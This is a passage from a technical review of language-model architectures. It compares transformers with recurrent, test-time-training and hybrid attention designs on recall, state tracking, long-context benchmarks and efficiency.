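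Jelassi and colleagues tested copying with models of about 160 million parameters, using random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy. In a second test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until every model copied them perfectly. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while a transformer with a suitable position scheme copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly. The transformer had learned to search the original string for the last few letters it had written and copy the letter that came next. As expected with this method, it began to fail when the same run of five or more letters appeared twice in the string.

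In another test, models had to find a short sequence in a string and write the letters after it. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the sequence came after the string, but did perfectly when the sequence came first, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. A fixed-size memory therefore works well when the model is told what to look for before it reads the input.

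The same weakness appeared in larger models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. They gave each model a list of names with phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models generally predicted text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size, as measured by perplexity. Mamba's memory had enough bits for the texts in these tests, so the counting limit can't explain the failures.

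Average perplexity hides this weakness because few tokens depend on recall. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with older alternatives, including an early RWKV, on tokens that complete a rare word pair seen earlier in the text, such as *Rice* after *Tim* in a story that has already mentioned Tim Rice. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than an attention-free model 20 times its size.

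They also designed a test called multi-query associative recall. The input lists pairs such as *A 4, B 3, C 6*, then repeats the letters in a different order, and the model has to give the number for each. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) used the test to compare six kinds of layer with memories of different sizes. Within each kind, a larger memory almost always gave better recall. Attention had perfect recall, but its cache grows with the text. Of the earlier alternatives, Mamba did best for a given amount of memory. The paper also proved that any recurrent model needs a memory that grows in proportion to the input to solve this task.

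The following results from the 2024 paper are for models with about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.48 |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| SQuAD, questions about a paragraph | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| SWDE, facts from web pages | 42.0 | 25.9 |
| FDA, facts from regulatory documents | 73.2 | 12.9 |

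Newer recurrent layers still have the problem. On the FDA test, the transformer that Lahoti and colleagues trained scored 58.4, while Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet scored between 23 and 30. Siems and colleagues got 30.4 with Kimi Delta Attention, and 64.8 when a quarter of the layers used attention instead. Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to appear mostly alongside attention.

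Recurrent models can work better than transformers on texts longer than those they were trained on. In the Mamba-3 comparison, the transformer found no needles in texts of 4,096 tokens, twice its training length, while Gated DeltaNet found 99.8% in the simplest version of the test. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's position rotation may cause this failure. Developers can address it by training on longer texts, but training cannot remove the counting limit on a fixed-size memory.

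### Why a recurrent layer can lose track

State tracking needs much less memory than recall. Five shuffled cups have only 120 possible arrangements, which fit in 7 bits. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that S4 and Mamba are within TC⁰, the same complexity class that limits a transformer in a single pass. This holds even though both update a memory after every token, which seems ideal for state tracking.

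The proof expands the recurrence into one long sum, in which each token's contribution is multiplied by the transition of every later token. In Mamba, these transitions act on each entry of the state separately, so the calculation consists of products and sums of ordinary numbers, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can calculate for any length of text. In S4, the transition is the same at every step, so the products are powers of one fixed-size matrix, which such circuits can also calculate. If the conjecture used for transformers is true, then neither model can track five cups through lists of every length.

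Part of the difficulty is that the result of a series of swaps depends on their order, unlike the product of a series of numbers. Merrill and colleagues show that following chess moves, running Python code and keeping track of people who trade objects can all contain the cup problem. In their experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers failed to learn to combine long series of rearrangements, while an old-fashioned recurrent network learned to do so with a single layer.

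### Reflections and rotations

Many recurrent layers can't even solve parity, the task of reading a series of 0s and 1s, where each 1 flips a light switch, and giving the switch's final position. Parity is within TC⁰, so a different limit must cause this failure. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the range of the gates.

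A single-number memory could solve parity by starting at 1 and multiplying by −1 for every 1 in the input. Mamba's gates lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the memory but never reverse its sign. In a long run of 1s, the memory settles towards a value or keeps growing in one direction, and rounding eventually makes odd and even counts look the same. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. A negative eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction, and a pair of complex eigenvalues produces a rotation.

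For the delta rule, the remedy is to let β go up to 2 instead of 1. With a key of length 1, the update multiplies the memory along that key by 1 − β, which can then be as low as −1. At β = 2 the transition is a mirror reflection. If the key is (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps two entries of the memory:

I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

So a memory with one entry per cup can follow any series of swaps, which is probably impossible for a transformer that answers immediately. The layer can still be trained in chunks. The proof by Merrill and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because the proof covers only transitions that act on each entry separately or stay the same at every step, and the delta rule's transitions do neither. Grazzi and colleagues tested the change in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Performance on ordinary text stayed about the same, and DeltaNet's perplexity on code and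 mathematics improved.

Negative numbers only help with cycles of two. To track whose turn it is in a three-player game, a memory could rotate by 120 degrees after each turn, returning to its starting position after three. Mamba-3 rotates pairs of memory entries by an angle calculated from the token. Its software gets the same result by rotating the keys and queries instead, as transformers do to mark position, except that Mamba-3's angles depend on the text.

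Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. In the table, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The arithmetic tasks keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
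| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, found the same pattern. Mamba-3 scored 95% on counting in threes, but less than 1% without rotation or with a fixed rotation. They also trained language models with and without rotation on texts of 2,000 tokens. The models with rotation were better at predicting longer books, at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens. On a set of long-text tasks, rotation raised the score of a 444-million-parameter model from 10.6 to 13.2, but slightly lowered that of a 187-million-parameter model, from 9.8 to 9.5.

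Mamba-3 rotates the memory in fixed planes, and rotations in the same plane give the same result in any order. According to theoretical work that Siems and colleagues cite, a single such layer therefore can't track even three cups as they are shuffled.

### Complex KDA

Siems and colleagues found that Kimi Delta Attention can perform rotations whose order matters after a small change that lets β go up to 2 and the gates range from −1 to 1. A gate of −1 on one channel is a reflection, and the delta rule supplies another when β is 2. Two reflections in mirrors at an angle θ make a rotation by 2θ. With gates (−1, 1) and the key (1, 1)/√2, the memory turns by 90 degrees. A different key gives a different rotation, and with three or more channels it can also change the plane of rotation. Gated DeltaNet can't do this in one step because its single gate applies equally to all directions.

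One layer of this design, Complex KDA, can provably track any series of rearrangements of three or four objects. Under a mild assumption, one layer can't do this for five objects when each token can rearrange all five, which can take up to four swaps. Three layers are enough for five objects, while the known construction for Gated DeltaNet uses four.

After training on sequences of up to 32 tokens, one layer of Complex KDA continued to track three and four objects on longer sequences, while versions with only one of the two changes failed. Its accuracy with four objects still declined at long lengths, and these were the best results of three training runs. On a harder task that uses half of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the layer failed to learn from a normal random start, although suitable weights exist in theory. A smaller model learned the task after the researchers set its initial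 weights close to their theoretical solution.

The new ability made almost no difference to ordinary language modelling. At 1.3 billion parameters, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on common-sense questions, and the standard version with the same training averaged 54.09%. On FDA recall, Complex KDA scored 31.5 and the standard version scored 30.4. Complex KDA ran at 96–97% of the standard version's speed. The trained model used rotations, mostly in its first two layers, but Siems and colleagues don't yet know what purpose they serve.

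Common-sense questions rarely involve long series of changes, so they are a poor test of state tracking. Running code or following an agent's changes to a set of files would be better tests. A transformer can already handle such tasks by writing down each intermediate state, but this takes time and fills its cache. A recurrent layer that tracked the state in its memory could make much of that writing unnecessary. The largest language models in these state-tracking studies had only 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a large reasoning model would gain.

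## Layers that learn while they read

Each DeltaNet update is one step of gradient descent on the error in the value that the memory returns for a key. In effect, while reading the input, the layer trains a very small model, the matrix W, to predict each value from its key. A neural network trained the same way can replace the matrix, and its weights then become the memory. This is the basic idea of test-time training.

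A network can store relationships that a matrix can't. If a matrix returns 5 for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has to return 10 for (1, 1), because its output for the sum of two keys is the sum of its outputs for each key. A two-layer network can return 5 for all three. It can also have more weights than a matrix for keys of the same size.

### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a layer that computes a key, a value and a query for each token, as attention does. Its memory is a network f with weights W. The inner loss measures how badly f predicts the value from the key:

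ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

This is the sum of the squared errors across the value's entries. The layer takes one step to reduce it, then outputs what the updated network returns for the query:

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

output = f(q; W)

Here ∇ℓ(W) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate.

An outer loop, which is ordinary pretraining, prepares the model to learn this way. It adjusts the learning rate, the starting weights W₀, and the matrices that produce keys, values and queries so that the whole model predicts text well after the inner updates. Suppose the memory had a single weight whose ideal value was 4 for some documents and 6 for others, and one inner step covered half the distance. Starting from 0 would leave an error of 2 or 3, while starting from 5 would leave an error of 0.5. To find good starting weights, the outer loop has to compute how they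 affect the result of each inner update, which requires gradients of gradients.

If f is a matrix that changes after every token, this layer is DeltaNet, apart from some normalisation and a residual connection. Sun and colleagues compared TTT-Linear, where f is a matrix, and TTT-MLP, where f is a two-layer network, with a transformer and Mamba. Their models had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 26 billion tokens for the largest.

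On texts of 2,000 tokens, the designs performed about equally well, and TTT-Linear trained 10% faster than the transformer. On books of 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while the transformer, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP kept improving. TTT-MLP did better than TTT-Linear on long texts for the same amount of arithmetic, but it took much longer to run. Sun and colleagues left open whether any version with a more complex memory would be worth the extra time.

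### Surprise and forgetting in Titans

Google's Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) introduced in *Titans*, uses the same inner loss but changes the update:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + S

M stands for the memory network's weights. The gradient measures surprise, because it is large when the memory's prediction for a key is far from the actual value. S carries past surprise forward, and α controls forgetting. The layer calculates η, θ and α from each token.

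If η stayed at 0.8, a surprising token would change the memory again at 80% strength on the next token, then at 64%, and so on, adding up to five times the original step. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to how people remember the whole period around a shocking event. The analogy is loose because the formula stores the surprising token more strongly, not the tokens that follow it. If α stayed at 0.001, 37% of a stored association would remain after 1,000 tokens and almost nothing after 10,000.

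The version of Titans that does best on long texts also uses attention. It splits the text into segments and looks up each segment in the memory. Attention then processes the segment together with what the memory returned, and the result updates the memory.

The models had 170 million to 760 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens, or 30 billion for the largest. The baselines included a transformer, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and the test-time training layer by Sun and colleagues. At 760 million parameters, Titans averaged 52.5% on common-sense questions, compared with 48.6% for the transformer and 51.4% for the best earlier hybrid. In the hardest of three needle tests, at 16,000 tokens, Titans found 95% of the needles and its memory module without attention found 81%. Mamba-2, DeltaNet and the test-time training layer found none. The memory module trained slightly more slowly than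 Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and adding layers slowed it further.

Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through very long documents, and that it handles more than 2 million tokens. In the part of the test with the longest documents, they had fine-tuned Titans on the benchmark's tasks, while GPT-4 had no such training, so the comparison is a poor guide to how Titans would do as a general-purpose model.

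### End-to-end test-time training

In both of these designs, the memory learns to predict values from keys, which only indirectly helps the model predict text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduces TTT-E2E, a transformer that trains on predicting the text itself as it reads. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step to reduce its prediction error on them, updating one feed-forward layer in each of the last quarter of its blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer, which stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

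The outer loop, meaning pretraining that takes the updates into account, makes a large difference. In a small experiment without attention, updates of this kind barely helped a model with ordinary pretraining. A model pretrained with the outer loop did almost as well as one with full attention, though on texts of only 128 tokens.

The main experiment used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 164 billion tokens, with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The six baselines included full attention and models that combined windowed attention with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. TTT-E2E predicted text better on average than full attention at every length, while the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models fell behind as texts grew. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

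Most of the test-time training model's lead over full attention came from tokens early in the text, including the first 1,000, which it processed before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it has this early advantage because its weights only have to suit the current stretch of text, and later updates will adapt them to the rest. Near the end of the text, the two models were almost equal. The experiment therefore shows that test-time training can perform about as well as full attention on long texts, but not that it makes better use of them.

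It fell behind at recall. The table shows the percentage of needles found in the simplest test and the share of the text that the attention window covers.

| Text length (tokens) | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Share of text in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 46 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 24 | 25 |
| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 128,000 | 99 | 6 | 6 |

TTT-E2E found the needle about as often as the needle was inside the window, so the weight updates evidently added almost nothing. Each update averages the gradients of 1,000 tokens, so a single odd sentence has little influence. Remembering that sentence also barely helps predict the rest of the text. Tandon and colleagues regard the poor recall as a consequence of compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant.

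### Hope and memory that lasts

These three designs all start each new text from the same W₀, so whatever the model learned from one conversation is gone in the next. A developer could save the changed weights instead, but the outer loop prepared the model to learn from one text, not from months of accumulated updates.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make some of the learning last. It describes a model as parts that change at different speeds. A standard transformer has only the two extremes, because attention takes in each new token immediately and the feed-forward weights never change after training. The paper's continuum memory system adds speeds in between, using a chain of feed-forward networks. One might change every 512 tokens, the next every 4,096 and a third every 32,768. A slower network may still hold information that a faster one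 has overwritten.

Hope, the test model, combines this chain with a modified version of Titans. Ordinary Titans uses fixed matrices to produce the keys and values, while Hope uses small memories that also change during reading. These memories produce the learning rate and the forgetting rate too, so the way the model learns depends on what it has read.

The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters and used 100 billion training tokens. It averaged 58.0% on common-sense questions, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. It also solved parity and several similar state-tracking tasks perfectly, while the transformer failed at parity. After fine-tuning on BABILong, Hope still did well at 10 million tokens. In the same test, Titans' performance fell quickly after 1 million, short of the 2 million claimed in the earlier paper.

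Hope and Titans were still worse than the transformer at exact recall. On the FDA recall test, the transformer scored 67.3, Hope 41.9 and Titans 37.6. When the task was to find a long random identifier in a text of 16,000 tokens, the transformer succeeded 41% of the time, Hope 25% and Titans 21%.

To test lasting memory, Behrouz and colleagues took existing Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and made their feed-forward layers adaptable, with different layers changing at different speeds. They then trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context window did far worse than when it learned each language separately. Hope with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as when it learned them separately. This is evidence against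 rapid forgetting over two tasks, but only weak evidence about how much a model would forget over a year of use. Such a model would also be harder to test for safety before release, because its weights would keep changing.

A later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), questions whether Hope's method is enough. It argues that updates made during use mainly strengthen what the model happens to retrieve, and fail to connect new knowledge with old. It proposes an offline stage, similar to sleep, in which the model consolidates what it has learned.

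### Updates have to happen in order

Each update to the memory depends on the one before, so the updates can't run in parallel. Designers therefore process tokens in batches. Sun and colleagues calculated the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the weights at the end of the previous batch. With larger batches, the layer runs faster but learns less. In a model with 125 million parameters, going from a single batch of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any one change.

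Tandon and colleagues needed batches of 1,000 tokens, since smaller ones were unstable and used the hardware poorly. Within a batch, the model has to rely on attention to remember recent tokens. Training is also slow because it requires computing gradients of gradients. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the pretraining, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. It was slightly faster only at 128,000 tokens. They suggest starting from an existing transformer, which would limit the slow training to a short final stage.

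The speed tests don't measure the extra storage needed to serve many users. Each conversation changes its own copy of the memory's weights, so the server can't share them between users. In the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, the memory has 88 million weights, which take up 176 MB per conversation at 2 bytes per weight. That is small compared with the KV cache for a long conversation, but even a short conversation needs the full 176 MB after its first update.

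Some newer designs reduce the sequential work. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) has all layers share one memory, so the software can merge their updates into a single operation. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) shows that many layers trained to predict values from keys can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, which can run fully in parallel. The paper also disputes that these layers work by memorising key–value pairs. A result from Tandon and colleagues fits this view. When they made such a layer look up the current key instead of a separate query, the model's loss rose by only 0.001, which they consider insignificant. That change should matter a good deal if the layer were a true lookup table.

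### Outside tests and larger models

Google published Titans without code, and Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri had to fill several gaps in the description to rebuild it for *Titans Revisited* (2025). Their small version guessed masked words about as accurately as a standard model (5.5% against 5.6%), and removing the memory reduced its accuracy to 5.2%. The memory helped more in film recommendation, but the model still did slightly worse than the baseline. When they froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on new text, performance hardly changed. Their texts had at most 512 tokens, so the study doesn't test the claims about long inputs.

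*On Memory* (2025) tested a Titans-like memory in models that predict the next frame of a video. These models did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. One suggested reason is that Titans stores surprising information, while the next frame depends mostly on recent information.

The closest thing to a large outside test of Titans is a 3-billion-parameter model with a similar key–value memory, which Tandon and colleagues used as a baseline. At 128,000 tokens, it found 1% of the needles in the simplest needle-in-a-haystack test. This is only partial evidence against Titans, because the model lacked Titans' own rules for surprise and forgetting. The group also wasn't neutral, since Yu Sun led both this project and the one on the original test-time training layers.

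In 2026, several groups worked on adding test-time training to models that had already been trained. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that layers designed to replace attention require expensive pretraining from scratch, which makes them impractical for most large models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method for existing transformers that needs little extra training (0.4 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters). The paper reports better results on long inputs with no loss of general ability. However, the tests gave the models at most 32,000 tokens at a time, a length that full attention already handles with moderate computation.

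## Mixing attention with fixed-size memory

Neither better update rules nor test-time training has made recurrent layers as good as attention at exact recall, so most designers who use recurrent layers keep attention in part of the network. These models are called hybrids. When researchers hold the data and model size fixed, hybrids mostly match or beat transformers. Many of the models compared were small, though, and the Chinese company MiniMax went back to full attention after its large hybrid turned out to be worse at multi-step reasoning.

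### How the two kinds of layer share the work

Suppose a hybrid model processes a novel using a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. Each recurrent layer updates its memory after every token and adds what it retrieves from that memory to the residual stream. When the word *she* reaches the attention layer, its vector can already contain information about who *she* is and where the scene takes place. The attention layer computes a query from that vector and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. If the next word is a hotel room number from 200 pages earlier, attention can retrieve the exact number, which the recurrent memories have probably lost.

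Some tasks need both state tracking and recall. A program might store a long list of 0s and 1s, set *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, swap their values many times, and then look up entry *a* in the list. Finding the final value of *a* requires state tracking, and reading the entry requires recall. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet can solve this problem in a single pass. Under standard conjectures, neither kind of layer can do so alone. In the paper's experiments with small models, the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the programs got harder, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect. Without the negative eigenvalues described earlier, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% after 128 updates, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

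*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that hybrids that write out their work can do some tasks with less writing. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

The same division of labour appears in ordinary text. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Olmo 3 uses only attention, while Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability than Olmo 3 when the token was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as *of*. Its advantage almost disappeared on tokens that completed a repeated phrase. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role,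 and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

### Mixing by layer or by head

Most hybrids alternate whole attention layers with whole recurrent layers. A designer can also split the heads within a layer, so that some use attention and others use a recurrent update on the same input. Zhang and colleagues chose to alternate whole layers in Kimi Linear because that design is simpler to run and trains more stably.

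In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), Bae, Acun and colleagues compared both methods at Meta. They trained models of about a billion parameters with the same amount of computation, then fine-tuned them to summarise government reports.

| Model | Short-text accuracy (%) | Summary score | Cache at 8,000 tokens (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 52.0 | 20.6 | 256 |
| Mamba-2 only | 53.5 | 13.1 | 13 |
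| Sliding windows, with some full attention | 53.8 | 18.9 | 63 |
| Mamba-2 and attention, mixed by layer | 54.0 | 19.6 | 43 |
| Mamba-2 and attention, mixed by head | 54.9 | 20.8 | 38 |

On its own, Mamba-2 beat the transformer on short texts but did far worse at summarising, which requires details from a long document. The hybrids closed most or all of that gap. They were also trained on about a fifth more text than the transformer, because each token took less computation. When Bae and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, the two hybrids still led on short texts, with 53.3% and 54.7%.

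In the model that mixes by head, only 2 of the 13 layers have split heads, and the other 11 use Mamba-2 alone. The two halves of a split layer produce outputs of different magnitudes, so the layer has to normalise them before combining them. The halves also have to complement each other. *RATTENTION* (2025) reports that putting linear attention and sliding windows in different heads worked poorly, probably because both favour recent tokens.

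A hybrid's performance also depends on where its attention layers are placed. Bae and colleagues found that putting attention in the first layer made a hybrid worse than a model with only one kind of layer. That first layer gave almost equal weight to all parts of the text, which they suspect interferes with Mamba's focus on nearby words. They recommend spreading the attention layers through the middle of the network. Merrill and colleagues got slightly better results by placing attention at every fourth layer than by concentrating it in the middle.

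### Kimi Linear's experiments

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of Kimi Delta Attention layers per attention layer in a small 16-layer model, keeping the computation and training settings the same. The cache sizes in the table follow from the share of layers that use attention.

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Cache compared with attention only |
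|---|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.66 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.65 | 25% |
| 7 | 5.70 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 5.82 | 6.25% |

A perplexity of 5.65 instead of 5.77 means the model gives each correct token about 2% more probability on average. The results for one and three recurrent layers are practically the same, so the smaller cache is the main reason to choose three. With seven, the model did just as well on its training text but worse on the validation text, which came from a different mix of sources.

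Zhang and colleagues then trained three larger models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion per token. The first used multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's compressed form of full attention, in every layer. The second had Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers, and the third was Kimi Linear. The long-input tests used 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Attention only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
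|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER (long input) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (long input) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 (long input) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (long input) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all long-input tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

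Kimi Linear had the best average, but the Gated DeltaNet hybrid was worse than attention alone on long inputs, so replacing three quarters of the attention layers isn't an improvement in itself. The attention-only model scored highest on LongBench v2 and Frames. Frames questions require combining facts from several documents, and LongBench v2 also tests reasoning more than retrieval. Kimi Linear trailed by less than two points on each, which is too small a gap to prove a weakness, though one would expect it to be weaker on this kind of task.

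The hybrid had a clearer lead in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and the attention-only model on the same mathematics problems with identical settings. Kimi Linear's accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and the gap kept widening. Kimi Linear also improved more on two separate tests, MATH500 and AIME 2025. This is the best evidence here that a hybrid can learn to write long chains of thought, though the training covered only mathematics.

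Kimi Linear reads prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the attention-only model, but it reads million-token prompts 2.9 times as fast. With a million tokens of context, it can also generate up to six times as many tokens per second, partly because its smaller cache lets a server handle more conversations at once.

### How much attention a hybrid needs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They combined six kinds of recurrent layer with full attention, at recurrent-to-attention ratios from 24:1 to 3:1, and tested each kind alone. In the larger models, accuracy on short-text benchmarks hardly changed with the ratio, but recall on RULER nearly doubled between 24:1 and 3:1. At 3:1, most hybrids came close to the transformer's recall score or exceeded it. Choosing the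 ratio by perplexity alone could easily leave a model with too little full attention.

Gated DeltaNet was the best recurrent layer on its own, but an older design called HGRN-2 did as well or better when combined with attention. RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate regardless of the text, had almost no recall even with attention layers added, so adding attention evidently doesn't make up for every weakness in the recurrent layers. None of these models had a context window longer than 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio of recurrent to attention layers could be different for long documents.

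Researchers don't agree on the best ratio of fixed-size memory layers to attention layers. Bae and colleagues got the lowest prediction error with equal numbers of Mamba-2 and attention layers, but recommend about five Mamba-2 layers per attention layer for efficiency. Merrill and colleagues tried ratios of 1:1, 3:1 and 7:1 with Gated DeltaNet, and 3:1 did best at a billion parameters. All three beat the transformer, while a 3:1 hybrid with Mamba-2 did slightly worse than the transformer at that size.

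### Larger comparisons

Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) was an early test at a realistic size. It compared a transformer with a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, both with 8 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Li and Merrill cite it as evidence that hybrids can beat transformers with the same training budget. On questions that require combining several documents, the hybrid seemed to have trouble in one version of a test but not in another. The researchers note that most of the prompts for these tasks had been optimised for transformers.

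Ai2 ran a larger comparison with Olmo Hybrid, using up to 6 trillion training tokens. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens, and its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. But three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding windows instead of full attention, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The experiment shows that recurrent layers can be better than windows, but it is weaker evidence about how they compare with full attention.

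Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models in a range of sizes, up to about a billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The curves predict that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same error at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, though the second figure is a long extrapolation. For a fixed, fairly large amount of computation, the predicted difference in error was small enough that it could be zero.

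They suggest that hybrids learn faster because they can express more kinds of computation. One of their own results counts against this explanation. Gated DeltaNet hybrids predicted text about as well without negative eigenvalues as with them, even though the hybrids without them are thought to be worse at state tracking.

Olmo Hybrid's lead on long inputs came from two changes. The models in the first two columns of RULER scores below use the same method to extend the position rotation to longer texts. For the third column, Merrill and colleagues removed the rotation from the attention layers.

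| Text length (tokens) | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid, with rotation | Olmo Hybrid, without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

A hybrid doesn't need the rotation because its recurrent layers read tokens in order and pass on information about position. Without the rotation, its attention layers never have to process angles they weren't trained on. At 64,000 tokens, the recurrent layers account for 6 points of the hybrid's 14-point lead, and removing the rotation accounts for the other 8.

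Olmo Hybrid lost some of its advantage over Olmo 3 after further training. When Merrill and colleagues trained both models on long written reasoning, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (55.2 against 57.6). AIME has 30 problems, so that gap is less than one problem. After two more stages, which trained the models to answer without long reasoning, the hybrid's AIME score was half of Olmo 3's (10.2 against 20.4). Merrill and colleagues took most of the training data from Olmo 3, so they think data adapted to the hybrid would help.

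Rounding errors may also have contributed. Chips round the numbers they calculate, and in a recurrent layer each error carries over into later updates of the memory. With the usual software settings, Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply. Merrill and colleagues prevented this either by switching off an optimisation, which made the model much slower, or by storing the memory at 32 bits per number.

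If the software works well, hybrids could reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning, because most of it goes into generating attempts. For attempts of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate that a full training run would take about 74,000 GPU-hours of generation with Olmo 3 and 44,000 with the hybrid, or 59,000 if the hybrid uses the slower setting.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

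In January 2025, MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, which mixes full attention with a recurrent layer called Lightning Attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports a RULER score of 0.963 on the shortest texts and 0.910 at a million tokens. But in October, the company released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers.

*Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) explains the decision. During development, the company's earlier hybrid seemed as good as full attention on widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where each step depends on a fact found in the one before. MiniMax designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. The company didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the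 hybrid had other weaknesses.

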